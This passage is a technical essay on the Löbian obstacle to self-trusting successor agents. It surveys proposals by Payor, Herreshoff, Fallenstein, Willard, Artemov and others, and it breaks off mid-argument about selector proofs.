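*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a post by the LessWrong user cousin_it, reduces the successor problem to a small puzzle. Somebody either asks a program X whether it would like some chocolate, or gives it the source code of a program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is good if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. The puzzle is to write a good program that accepts a wide range of successors.

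A program that accepts no successors is good but useless for this purpose. A program that accepts only exact copies of itself is also good, but it is useless because it would reject a copy with one irrelevant comment added. A third program accepts Y if PA proves that Y is good. It rejects itself, because PA could prove it good only by proving "if □good(Y), then good(Y)" for every Y. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that every Y is good, including any Y that refuses chocolate, so PA would be inconsistent.

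A tempting repair is to accept Y if PA proves "if X is good, then Y is good". X then accepts itself, but unfortunately it accepts everything else as well:

1. By the definition of good, if X accepts Y and X is good, then Y is good. PA can prove this.
2. "X accepts Y" means that PA proves "if X is good, then Y is good".
3. So PA proves that *if* the conditional "if X is good, then Y is good" is provable, it is true.
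4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the conditional, and X accepts Y.

The argument works for every Y, including programs that refuse chocolate.

The post then gives a version that works by counting steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts chocolate, and it accepts a program Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X obviously accepts itself. It is also good, provided PA is sound. X cannot lose in one step, so no successor it accepts can lose in one step. X therefore cannot lose in two steps, and the same argument rules out every larger number of steps.

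James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) takes a different route, which changes what the program has to prove about its successors. Write good\*(X) for:

X says yes to chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, □good\*(Y).

The definition refers to itself, but only inside the provability operator, so the construction behind the fixed-point lemma makes it legitimate. Payor's program X\* accepts chocolate, and it accepts Y exactly when T proves good\*(Y).

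To accept itself, X\* needs a proof of good\*(X\*), and the only part that needs an argument is "for every Y that X\* accepts, □good\*(Y)". X\* accepts Y exactly when □good\*(Y) holds, so it only has to prove "if □good\*(Y), then □good\*(Y)", which is trivial. This is like stopping the reservoir argument after step 2. The agent proves that any successor it accepts will come with a safety proof, which is enough under the definition of good\*.

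X\* also accepts every program that the version requiring a proof of good(Y) would accept, and it accepts that version itself. Payor describes the approach as old; another user had suggested it 13 years earlier.

X\* accepts itself, but this does not guarantee that its successors will say yes to chocolate. Suppose X\* accepts Y, and Y accepts Z. T then proves □good\*(Z), but concluding that T proves good\*(Z) requires assuming that T is right when it proves that a proof exists. Each further successor requires the same assumption. Payor assumes that T is sound. For programs that answer after a finite computation, it is enough that T never proves a false claim that some proof exists. Anyone who relies on the program must still make this assumption, although the program itself no longer has to.

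The new standard can fail when X\* reasons in N. N proves □_N of every sentence, so it proves good\*(Y) for any Y that it proves accepts chocolate. X\* therefore accepts a program that accepts everything, and that program then accepts a successor that refuses chocolate. The original standard would have excluded the program even in N, because N is consistent and proves that the program accepts such a successor. So the new standard makes self-approval easy partly by dropping a check that did not depend on soundness.

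The new standard also rejects some programs that it arguably should accept. One example is a program that accepts Y when it finds a proof of □good\*(Y), the relaxed licence discussed earlier. To approve this program, X\* would have to prove "if □□good\*(Y), then □good\*(Y)" for every Y. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove □good\*(Y) even for programs that refuse chocolate, and for those programs □good\*(Y) is false if T is sound. Payor calls the result brittle for this reason. It works because each successor itself searches for a proof at the point where the definition has its extra box.

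One reader objected that a self-referential definition like good\* usually has many solutions, so X\* might trust exact copies of itself but not programs written with a different solution. The reader withdrew the objection after noticing that Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

Another reader asked whether near-certainty would be enough. Each program could accept a successor with a small proven chance of failure, as long as the chances shrink fast enough down the chain. If the first chance is 1 in 2,000 and each later chance is half the previous one, the total risk stays below 1 in 1,000 however long the chain is. Payor agreed that something like this may be what we want in realistic settings, but the agent would then need a reason to trust its probabilities, he replied.

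### Whether the obstacle is real

One could argue that there was never a problem. A acts on its own proofs without first proving that T is sound, much as a chess program uses its rules without a premise that they are the real rules of chess. Every reasoner must assume, outside its logic, that its conclusions hold in the world. If A does this for its own proofs, it could do the same for someone else's proofs in T. On this view, Löb's theorem only shows that such trust cannot be a theorem of T.

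This is a fair account of where trust comes from, but it leaves open what A should do differently. If the trust doesn't affect how A chooses its actions, A still can't justify building B. If A adds "T is sound" to its axioms, it reasons in T+1 and can approve agents that reason in T, but not agents that share its new axiom.

The remaining option is a separate rule, the relaxed licence again, that lets A act on any proof in T, whoever found it. This rule lets A use an assistant that only supplies theorems. But B is supposed to act on its own proofs, and A has to approve B before those proofs exist. A could require B to submit each proof for checking before acting. That would be safe if A is, but B could then do only what A had approved in detail.

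Part of the disagreement is over what "trust" means. Changing the rule is enough if trusting B means accepting its proofs, but if it means putting B in charge, the obstacle remains for the agent Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described. They presented the obstacle as a difficulty for the obvious design, and went on to look for other designs that change the theory or the rule.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, tries to avoid Löb's theorem by changing the logic. Philosophers and computer scientists often describe an agent's knowledge with an operator K, where KA means "the agent knows that A". Löb's proof works for any operator that behaves enough like □, given sentences that can refer to themselves. The standard logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, meet the conditions. Both include positive introspection, KA → KKA, which corresponds to D3 and means that an agent that knows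 something also knows that it knows it.

These logics also have the axiom KA → A, because nobody can know something false. This is the soundness schema with K in place of □, so if the logic allows self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every sentence, true or false. The usual logic of belief, KD45, assumes only that the agent does not believe contradictions, but it fails too, in the same way as a theory that proves its own consistency.

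Ahrenbach therefore drops positive introspection and proposes two replacement logics. Both keep the axioms that knowledge is true and that beliefs are consistent. In the stronger logic, an agent that believes A must not also believe that it does not know A. In the weaker one, an agent that believes A must not *know* that it does not know A. The drawback is that an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it, though this may well be realistic for people.

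This does not help an agent that acts on proofs in T, because D3 holds for proofs in any theory with enough arithmetic, and the designer cannot remove it. The new logics also have a problem of their own, which follows from an argument Richard Montague published in 1963. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know L".

1. If the agent knows L, then L is true, so the agent does not know L.
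2. So the agent does not know L.
3. That is what L says, so the logic has proved L.
4. The agent knows whatever the logic proves, so it knows L, which contradicts line 2.

The argument uses only the axiom that knowledge is true and the rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves, not positive introspection. Ahrenbach keeps both the axiom and the rule. The new logics are consistent if their language has no sentences like L, but so are S4 and S5, which Ahrenbach rejects on the ground that humanlike agents can understand such sentences.

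## Agents that assume a limited form of their own soundness

The chain of agents from T+3 down to T ends because its numbering stops at zero. Numbering the theories upwards gives a chain with no last member, but every theory in it is inconsistent. Let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be theories in which each Dₙ consists of PA and uniform reflection for the next theory, Dₙ₊₁. An agent that reasons in D₀ could approve a successor that reasons in D₁, which could approve one that reasons in D₂, and so on without limit. The theories are inconsistent even though Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to them, since none has an axiom about its own soundness.

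### Why the plain list fails

Each theory's definition refers to the next theory, and there is no last theory to start from. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, shows that this circularity is harmless. The construction behind the fixed-point lemma defines all the theories at once, and if two lists of theories both fit the definition, each theory in one list is equivalent to the corresponding theory in the other.

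Unfortunately, a list of inconsistent theories fits it. If Dₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, so by reflection Dₙ proves every sentence as well. Since all lists that fit are equivalent, there is no consistent one. (The theory U, which asserts its own soundness, also fits the definition if we put it in every place on the list.)

A more direct argument shows what has to change. Let I be the sentence "every theory on the list is inconsistent".

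1. Suppose PA proves I.
2. Every Dₙ contains PA, so every Dₙ proves that Dₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. Every Dₙ also proves that Dₙ₊₁ is consistent, by reflection for 0=1.
4. So every Dₙ is inconsistent, which is what I says.

PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if I is provable in PA, then I". By Löb's theorem PA proves I, and PA is sound, so I is true.

For line 3, PA must be able to prove the general statement that every Dₙ proves the next theory consistent. The argument would therefore not apply to a list for which this statement is true but PA cannot prove it.

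### Herreshoff's repair

Marcello Herreshoff found a list of this kind, which appears in the 2013 paper with Yudkowsky. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0=1 in ZFC", and let Hₙ be PA together with the axioms

if ψ(n), then for every x, □A(x) → A(x)

where □ means provability in Hₙ₊₁. For any particular n, PA can settle ψ(n) by calculation. If ZFC is consistent, the answer is always yes, so each Hₙ proves uniform reflection for Hₙ₊₁, and each agent can approve the next. But PA cannot prove that the answer is always yes, because that is Con(ZFC). Line 3 therefore fails.

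The condition has to be about a theory stronger than PA. Suppose ψ(n) instead meant that n does not code a contradiction in PA. PA proves that each sentence ψ(n) is provable in PA, because if PA were inconsistent it would prove everything. PA could therefore prove line 3 for every n, which would make the list inconsistent again. A contradiction in ZFC need not imply one in PA, so this argument does not apply to Herreshoff's condition.

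The proof that H₀ is consistent starts inside ZFC, by supposing that ZFC is *in*consistent:

1. Let k be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZFC. PA refutes ψ(k), so the extra axioms of Hₖ add nothing, and Hₖ is equivalent to PA.
2. The theory before it is then PA+1, the one before that is PA+2, and so on back to H₀, which is PA+k.
3. ZFC proves that all these theories are sound. So H₀ is consistent.

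ZFC thus proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then H₀ is consistent", and hence "if H₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". If H₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that it is, and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem would make ZFC inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, H₀ is too. The same then holds for the rest of the list, because if Hₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Hₙ would prove both that Hₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent.

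### What these agents believe about set theory

Herreshoff's theories are consistent, but they prove something false. We can see this by adding Con(ZFC) to every Hₙ as an axiom. Con(ZFC) implies ψ(n) for every n, so each enlarged theory has unconditional reflection for Hₙ₊₁, and PA can prove this for all n at once.

Each enlarged theory also proves that the next one is consistent. If the next one were inconsistent, Hₙ₊₁ would refute Con(ZFC), and by reflection Con(ZFC) would be false, which contradicts an axiom of the enlarged theory. So the enlarged list has the property that made D₀, D₁, D₂, … inconsistent, and every theory on it is inconsistent. Every original Hₙ therefore refutes Con(ZFC).

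Every agent in the line therefore believes that ZFC is inconsistent and that ψ(k) fails for some k. The agent whose theory is Hₖ would have only PA to reason with and could not approve an equal, so each agent also believes that the line will end. If ZFC is consistent, both beliefs are false, and no experience will correct them. Whenever an agent checks another number and finds that ψ holds, it concludes that the failure lies further ahead. (If ZFC is inconsistent, the agents are right, and the line does break at k.)

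A different condition could not have made all the theories sound. Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved that no program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories each of which proves that the next is 2-consistent. A theory is 2-consistent if adding a true Π₂ sentence to it never produces a contradiction, so every sound theory is 2-consistent. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a machine can check the rest. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) extends the theorem to more complicated sequences.

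The proof applies Gödel's second theorem to the sequence as a whole. Let E be the sentence "such a sequence exists". Suppose E is true, and let S₀, S₁, S₂, … be such a sequence.

1. "From S₁ on, each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent" is a true Π₂ sentence, since it says that for every place on the list there is a proof. S₀ is 2-consistent, so adding this sentence to S₀ produces no contradiction.
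2. S₀ also proves that S₁ is 2-consistent. Together with the added sentence, this implies that S₁, S₂, … is a sequence of the required kind, and hence E.
3. So adding E to S₀ produces no contradiction, and neither does adding E to basic arithmetic, which S₀ contains.

Arithmetic with E as an axiom would therefore prove its own consistency. So it is inconsistent, and E is false.

Uniform reflection for a theory implies that the theory is 2-consistent. So if every theory on a list proves uniform reflection for the next, they cannot all be sound. A theory has the weaker property of 1-consistency if it never proves a false claim that some number passes a check. Pakhomov and Walsh also showed that this property allows such sequences. Herreshoff's theories lack even 1-consistency, because "some number codes a contradiction in ZFC" is a claim of that kind. Albert Visser's list, which Łełyk and Walsh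 reconstruct with the same condition about set theory, lacks it too.

### Trusting the next theory only to be consistent

One can make every theory sound by assuming less about the next one. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes work with Paul Christiano on a list in which Fₙ is PA plus one axiom:

if ψ(n), then Fₙ₊₁ is consistent

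Nearly the same proof as for Herreshoff's list shows that every Fₙ is consistent if ZFC is. All the added axioms are then true, so every Fₙ is sound. The argument that Hₙ refutes Con(ZFC) does not apply to Fₙ, because it uses reflection for the sentence "ZFC is inconsistent", and Fₙ has no reflection for sentences of that form.

Fₙ does prove that every Π₁ sentence provable in Fₙ₊₁ is true, since PA can show that a consistent theory containing PA proves no false Π₁ sentences. (A Π₁ sentence says that every number passes a given computable check.) This is enough for an agent whose goal is to prevent something from ever happening, such as the valley flooding, provided a machine can compute what the reservoir does up to any given time.

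Some positive goals also fit this form. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers an agent that adds up its rewards over all future time, giving later rewards less weight. Plan X is at least as good as plan Y if, for every pair of cut-off times, the reward from X up to the first cut-off plus the most that could still come after it is at least the reward from Y up to the second. If the rewards, the weights and the sum of all the weights are computable fractions, a machine can check each pair, so the comparison is a Π₁ sentence. The agent can then rely on its successor's proofs that one plan is at least as good as another.

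The theories still get weaker along the list, since Fₙ proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent and Fₙ₊₁ cannot prove this itself. But Fallenstein shows that the loss is limited when strength is measured by an ordinal, as logicians often do. The ordinals of F₀, F₁, F₂, … never rise, and ordinals cannot fall forever, so from some point on they are all the same.

### One theory with an unknown number in it

An agent on any of these lists has to change its theory whenever it hands over control, even if it only wants to keep running. According to *Vingean Reflection*, an account of a later MIRI workshop, such an agent would want to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code. Benja Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism*, also in the 2013 paper, lets an agent and its successors share a single theory.

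The theory, P, starts from PA and adds a new constant, κ, that stands for some unspecified whole number. For every formula A(x, κ), which may or may not mention κ, P has the axiom

if κ > 0, then for every x, □A(x, κ) → A(x, κ−1)

where □ means provability in P itself. So if P proves something about κ, and κ is not 0, then P may assume it about the number one below κ.

P's theorems are all true whatever number κ stands for. The proof is an induction on that number:

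- If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the new axioms are true.
- Suppose that the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything P proves is also true when κ is n. Now let κ be n+1, and suppose that P proves A(x, κ) for some x. The axiom says that A(x, n) is true, and it is, because P's theorems are true when κ is n.

The second step works because κ is only a symbol in P's proofs, so the number we choose for κ does not affect which sentences P proves.

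P proves "if κ > 0, then P is consistent", which is close to proving its own consistency, as Gödel's second theorem forbids. But P cannot prove κ > 0, because κ can be 0, so it never proves that it is consistent. Adding κ > 0 as an axiom would not help, because it would create a new theory whose proofs could use an assumption that P's reflection axioms do not cover.

### Handing over when κ is 3

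Suppose that the reservoir agent A may do something only after proving in P that the reservoir will then be safe for κ steps. It wants to put B, a faster agent with the same theory and rule, in charge from step 2 onwards. A reasons as follows:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is greater than 0, step 1 has to be safe. It is, because handing over control does not move the gates.
3. From step 2 on, B either leaves the gates alone, which is safe, or acts on a proof in P that the reservoir will be safe for κ steps. By the new axiom, it will then be safe for κ−1 steps.
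4. One step and κ−1 further steps make κ steps.

A can therefore build B, and B can build C by the same argument. The table shows the claims from A's position if κ is 3.

| Agent | Takes charge at | Steps for which A can rely on its proof | Which steps these are |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 1 | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| B | Step 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| C | Step 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | Step 4 | 0 | None |

The number 3 does not appear in any agent's program, so the same proof covers 1,000 steps if κ is 1,000. Since P's theorems are true for every value of κ, an observer who accepts the induction can conclude that the reservoir will be safe at every step. Agent A cannot conclude this because, as far as it can prove, κ might be 0, in which case "safe for κ steps" guarantees nothing.

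The rule does stop A from planning a disaster for later. If a plan opens all the gates ten steps from now, the claim that it is safe for κ steps is false when κ is 10 or more, so P does not prove that claim.

All this depends on PA, or whatever theory P starts from, being sound. Suppose we built P on N, the theory with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. P would prove □(0=1), and by the new axiom it would prove "if κ > 0, then 0=1". So it would prove that κ is 0. Every act is safe for zero steps, so the agent could open the gates during a flood without breaking its rule. No contradiction would ever show that something was wrong.

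The drop from κ to κ−1 also limits whom the agent can trust. Suppose A proves "opening gate 4 on Friday is safe for κ steps" and writes this in a notebook. On Friday, A reads the note and knows that the proof exists, but P's axiom lets it conclude only that opening the gate is safe for κ−1 steps, and the rule requires κ. A also cannot imitate an exact copy of itself that faces the same decision today, although it can put that copy in charge tomorrow. *Vingean Reflection* reports that Yudkowsky therefore thought the design passed the test of self-trust in letter but not in spirit.

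One reader of that account thought an agent was right not to imitate its copies. If an agent took the fact that it would do something as evidence that doing it was safe, anyone could tell the agent that it was about to open the gates. The agent would infer that opening them was safe and then open them. The account now includes the assumption that the copy reached its decision on its own.

### A version inside HOL4

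In 2015, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a relative of this design, called model polymorphism, in the proof assistant HOL4 (*Proof-producing reflection for HOL*). According to MIRI's *New paper*, Fallenstein did this because people who worked only on the theory might misjudge where the engineering would be hard.

The work involves two copies of higher-order logic. *Outer HOL* is the logic in which HOL4 proves theorems. *Inner HOL* is a formal description of the same logic, written in outer HOL as an object to reason about. The aim is to prove in outer HOL that if inner HOL proves the formula for A, then A holds.

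Kumar and colleagues had already proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model. This does not give A, because a model may interpret the formula's symbols in unexpected ways. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore build a particular model in which each symbol means the same as it does outside. They represent numbers and other objects of outer HOL by sets in the model, and their program works through a formula piece by piece. For example, it proves that the value of the term "the number after x" in the model is the set that represents the number after x. Once the program has covered the whole formula, the formula is true in the model exactly when it is true outside.

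MIRI reports that the main difficulty not expected from the theory came from HOL's own polymorphism, which lets one constant, such as the length of a list, apply to lists of any type. The program has to fix the meaning of such a constant separately for each type at which the formula uses it.

Harrison added an axiom about a large type, whereas Fallenstein and Kumar assume a type whose size is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*. Such a type is uncountable, larger than the set of all subsets of any smaller set, and larger than any union of smaller sets if there are fewer of them than the type has members. This assumption is stronger than the model needs, but it is standard in set theory.

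The theorem is then "if there is a strongly inaccessible type larger than the type of individuals, and inner HOL proves the formula for A, then A". It applies to any A that does not mention the large type, since that type cannot fit inside itself.

### From one update to any number

Suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file, and may install a new version of itself only with a proof in HOL that the new version is safe. The reflection theorem lets us verify this system. But the system accepts only proofs in plain HOL, which does not assume an inaccessible type, so the new version cannot justify its own updates in the same way.

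We could let those proofs assume that there is one inaccessible type. The model must then contain that type, so it has to be larger, and the theorem about the model assumes two inaccessible types. In general, to trust proofs that assume n inaccessible types, we must assume n+1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that we can't avoid this.

The solution is to let the number vary, as κ did. Let L(t) say that there are t inaccessible types, each larger than the one before. Let Safe(t, v) say that system v, together with every later version it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The first system, v₀, installs v only with a HOL proof of

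for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v)

Fallenstein and Kumar show that if HOL proves this sentence, then for every t, L(t+1) implies Safe(t, v). So if L(t+1) holds, every v that v₀ can install is safe for t updates, and since installing v is one update, v₀ is safe for t+1. If we also verify that v₀ behaves safely before any update, we have proved the displayed sentence for v₀, which could therefore install a copy of itself. Each update uses up one inaccessible type, but it also leaves one fewer update to cover.

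One has to assume L(t) for every t to conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates. ZFC with a *Mahlo cardinal*, an inaccessible cardinal with a great many other inaccessible cardinals below it, provides a model where this holds. That is a much stronger assumption than ZFC alone, though not an unusual one in set theory.

If the assumption were false, the update rule might allow a bad version. Suppose HOL could prove that there are no four nested inaccessible types. The displayed sentence would then be trivially true from t = 4 on, and v₀ could install a version that behaved well for three updates and overwrote the file after the fourth.

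### The procrastination paradox

In 2013, Yudkowsky described a different danger of trusting successors. Fallenstein and Soares explain it with an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step, the agent either presses the button or leaves it for the next step, when an identical agent will face the same choice. It may leave the button only if it can prove that someone will press it later.

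The agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or leave it. If the successor leaves it, the successor must have proved that someone will press the button later, and the agent assumes that the successor's proofs are right. The agent concludes that someone will press the button in either case, so it doesn't need to press it now. Every later agent reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button.

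The argument is like an induction without a base case, although each step seems fine. Each agent relies on the next one's proof, and no agent has its own reason to expect that the button will be pressed. The problem arises even if the agents can't prove arbitrary sentences. They only need to trust their successors about what will happen at some unspecified time.

Herreshoff's agents do have that much trust, so they postpone the task forever. Hₙ proves the false statement "someone will press the button". This belief is coherent because the agents, mistaken about ZFC, expect the line to reach an agent that can reason only in PA. That agent could not justify leaving the button and would have to press it, but no such agent exists if ZFC is consistent.

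A sound theory prevents this. If every agent left the button, the first agent's proof that someone would press it would have led to a false conclusion, and a sound theory has no such proofs. Some agent must therefore fail to find a proof and press the button. The designs differ in where the proof breaks down:

| Theory | Is the agent entitled to rely on its successor's proof? | Result |
|---|---|---|
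| ZFC for every agent | No, by Löb's theorem | It presses the button |
| Herreshoff's Hₙ | Yes | Nobody ever presses it |
| Fallenstein's Fₙ | No, because "someone will press it" is not a Π₁ sentence | It presses the button |
| P, with the constant κ | Only if κ > 0, which P does not prove | It presses the button |

Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Löbian obstacle helps in the first row, because an agent that cannot trust its successor has to do the task itself. Any design that removes the obstacle must therefore avoid bringing the paradox back.

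Refusing to rely on successors for anything that must happen "eventually" is a restriction, since a faster successor might be better placed to do the task. Setting a deadline avoids this restriction. A machine can check the claim "someone presses the button within 100 steps", so an agent reasoning in Fₙ can leave the task to its successor. An agent reasoning in P can do the same if its rule is that nobody misses a deadline in the next κ steps. At step 100, leaving the button unpressed would break the rule for every κ above 0, so the agent in charge cannot prove that leaving it unpressed is acceptable, and presses it.

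## Weaker certificates that a system can prove about itself

The designs in the last section all add an axiom that some theory's proofs are reliable. Another approach is to find a statement about a theory's own proofs that is weak enough for the theory to prove. Logicians have found such certificates by giving up part of arithmetic, by certifying proofs one at a time, and by replacing truth with a weaker notion. None of these results contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A certificate would help the reservoir agent, which knew □A and needed A, only if it let the agent infer A from □A.

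### Arithmetic without multiplication

We can extend any theory to one that proves its own consistency in one line. The method behind the fixed-point lemma lets us add an axiom that amounts to "these axioms, including this one, do not prove 0=1". But if the original theory contains PA, the extended theory is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem, so the added axiom is false.

*Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard, 2001) calls a theory self-justifying if it is consistent and proves its own consistency. The paper's examples contain an axiom of the kind just described. They stay consistent because they cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

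Such a theory can still express individual multiplications. It has symbols for subtraction and division instead of addition and multiplication, so it can state 7 × 8 = 56 as "56 divided by 7 is exactly 8". None of its functions, which also include the logarithm and the maximum of two numbers, gives a result larger than its largest input. However, the theory cannot prove that x × y exists for all x and y.

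How much arithmetic has to go depends on which proofs the consistency statement covers. Ordinary proofs can use lemmas: one proves A, proves A → B, and combines the two. Cut-free proofs do without this step and can be enormously longer as a result. For theories that have PA's Π₁ theorems, the trade-off looks like this:

| What the theory can prove about all numbers | Which of its own proofs it can prove free of contradiction |
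|---|---|
| Any two have a sum and a product | None |
| Any two have a sum | Cut-free proofs |
| Neither of these, nor even that each has a next number | Ordinary proofs |

A later paper, *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), calls the multiplication axiom the "trigger-point" for Gödel's theorem for cut-free proofs. A rough explanation is that multiplication makes numbers grow much faster than addition does. If we start from 2, doubling n times gives a number with about n binary digits, but squaring n times gives one with about 2ⁿ. A short proof can then establish that there are numbers far longer than the proof, and numbers of that length can code proofs.

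Löb's argument fails in the last row because it uses D2, which puts two proofs end to end to make a third. The third proof has a larger Gödel number than either of the others, and a theory that cannot show that larger numbers always exist cannot show that this proof exists.

These theories are strong in other ways. For any consistent theory that contains PA, Willard constructs a self-justifying theory that proves all the Π₁ theorems of the original, rewritten in terms of subtraction and division. The self-justifying theory cannot prove that the rewritten sentences are equivalent to the originals. Even N, with its false axiom that PA is inconsistent, would be a harmless starting point, because the construction takes only Π₁ theorems from it and a consistent theory that contains PA proves no false Π₁ sentences.

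None of this fully delivers the step from □A to A. Willard proves a version of Löb's theorem for these theories too: if such a theory is consistent and has PA's Π₁ theorems, it cannot prove □A → A for every Π₁ sentence A, even if it drops all the axioms about growth. It can have a weaker principle, which the paper calls tangibility reflection:

if A is provable and x is tangible, then A holds up to x

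Here "A holds up to x" means that each "for every number" in A covers only the numbers up to x. A number x is tangible if there is a number above x+1, above some fixed multiple of x, or above some fixed power of x, depending on the theory. Every ordinary number is tangible, but the theory cannot prove this in general.

If the reservoir agent used such a theory, and its successor had proved that the reservoir will be safe at every future step, the agent could conclude that the reservoir will be safe up to any tangible step. As with the constant κ, an observer who knows more arithmetic than the agent can conclude that it will always be safe.

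If A is a pure existence claim, it contains no "for every number" to cut short, and the theory does prove □A → A. The case where A is 0=1 gives consistency. This is the reverse of Fallenstein's theories Fₙ, which can rely on the next theory for Π₁ sentences but not for existence claims. (Herreshoff's agents put off pressing the button forever because they trusted existence claims. If the theory is sound, that cannot happen.)

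Willard admits that the theories are awkward, but offers them as a partial explanation of how people find the confidence to reason at all when no conventional theory can assume its own consistency. He suggests that someone who proves A may assume that A holds for numbers of reasonable size. This is an appealing description of people, but an agent that could not prove that there is always a next day would find it hard to plan.

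The consistency axiom is also an assumption that the designer adds. PA with the same kind of axiom has an equally short proof of its own consistency, yet it is inconsistent. The good theories differ in that each has a proof in ordinary mathematics, outside the theory, that it is consistent if the theory it started from is.

### A separate proof for each derivation

Artemov keeps all of PA and changes the certificate to a selector proof. C(n) is the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0=1". A selector proof of the series C(0), C(1), C(2), … has two parts. The *selector* is a procedure that computes a PA proof of each C(n), and the *verifier* is a single PA proof that the selector always succeeds. The selector has to be primitive recursive, which roughly means that a program can compute it using only loops whose length is known before they start.

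The same definition works for other series of sentences. Artemov (2024) argues in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* that mathematicians have always accepted such proofs without naming them. For example, the principle of complete induction says that if a property holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every number. PA cannot state this as one sentence, because it needs a separate sentence for each property. But a recipe turns any formula into a PA proof of complete induction for that formula, and people readily say that arithmetic proves complete induction.

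The selector proof of PA's consistency, which first appeared in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), gets around Tarski's theorem in a standard way. For each n there is a formula Trₙ that defines truth, not for all arithmetical sentences, but for those with at most n alternating blocks of quantifiers. Given a derivation D in PA, the selector does the following:

1. It finds an n large enough for every formula in D.
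2. It proves that the axioms used in D are true according to Trₙ.
3. It proves that the rules of inference preserve this kind of truth, so every line of D has it.
4. It proves that 0=1 is not true according to Trₙ, and concludes that D does not prove 0=1.

PA can prove that this recipe works for every D. It still does not prove Con(PA), because n depends on D and no single n is large enough for all derivations.

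Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) makes this explanation exact. A selector proof is compact if all the proofs it produces use axioms from one finite part of PA. PA proves uniform reflection for each finite set of its own axioms, so a compact selector proof of C(0), C(1), C(2), … yields an ordinary PA proof of "for every x, C(x)". That sentence is Con(PA), which PA cannot prove, so there is no compact selector proof of PA's consistency. The recipe above is not compact, because it needs induction for increasingly complicated formulas as n grows. Artemov's *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only compact consistency proofs.

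*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the method to the set theory ZF and its extensions. Its selector collects the finitely many axioms that D uses, proves in the theory itself that they are consistent, and derives that D does not end in 0=1.

### A bad theory can have one too

The simple selector mentioned earlier also fits the definition. If n codes a derivation of 0=1, the selector derives C(n) from that contradiction. Artemov calls this way of deriving C(n) a "fake proof" and excludes it by requiring an informal argument that shows why no derivation ends in 0=1. Formalising that argument in PA then only confirms that it has no hidden assumptions.

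In the survey of November 2026, Artemov answers the objection that excluding contrived selectors brings informal judgement into a supposedly formal certificate. He replies that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem needs the same kind of judgement. PA proves the "consistency" statement built from Rosser's variant of provability, and logicians set that result aside because the statement does not properly express consistency, so they cannot consistently object when someone else excludes a contrived selector.

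This is a fair reply to the objection, but excluding contrived selectors is not enough to protect against bad theories, because the serious selector works for them too. Artemov shows that *every* theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, which includes N, has a selector proof of its own consistency by the truth-definition method. At step 2, N has to prove that its false axiom is true according to Trₙ, and it can because it proves the axiom. N therefore has a serious selector proof of its consistency, even though it also proves that it is inconsistent.

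Even an inconsistent theory passes this test. In the 2024 version of the recipe, the selector first proves the conjunction of all the lines of D, most easily by copying out D. If D were a derivation of 0=1, the selector's proof that D contains no contradiction would then include that derivation.

Artemov is right that the informal argument fails for an inconsistent theory. But anyone who accepted the axioms of such a theory would find the argument just as convincing as we find it for PA, and would be in much the same position as Martin-Löf in 1971. The 2024 paper comes close to conceding this when it says that the value of the proof "depends on how much trust we invest into T itself". Artemov claims that someone who trusts T can establish its consistency without extending that trust to T₁, then to a theory that proves T₁ consistent, and so on.

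### How far selectors reach

A result of Gadsby shows how much a selector proof amounts to. Suppose a machine can check, for any given number, whether it has the property F. Then PA has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2), … exactly when PA proves

if PA is consistent, then for every x, F(x)

When F(x) is "x does not code a contradiction in W", for a theory W, PA selector-proves that W is consistent exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then W is consistent". Ignjatović had noticed this connection in 1994. If W is PA itself, the conditional becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which PA trivially proves, so PA selector-proves its own consistency.

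That makes PA's certificate for itself look empty, but the equivalence concerns whether *some* selector exists, and Gadsby notes that the selectors it supplies do not meet Artemov's informal requirement. Gadsby takes no side in the dispute and treats selector proofs as a technical tool, which seems to be their clearest use. Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov have used them to show that if PA is consistent, it remains consistent when one adds slow consistency, a weakened form of Con(PA).

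The full sentence Con(PA) is out of reach. In 2019, Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently told Artemov that PA cannot selector-prove the consistency of PA + Con(PA). The argument is short:

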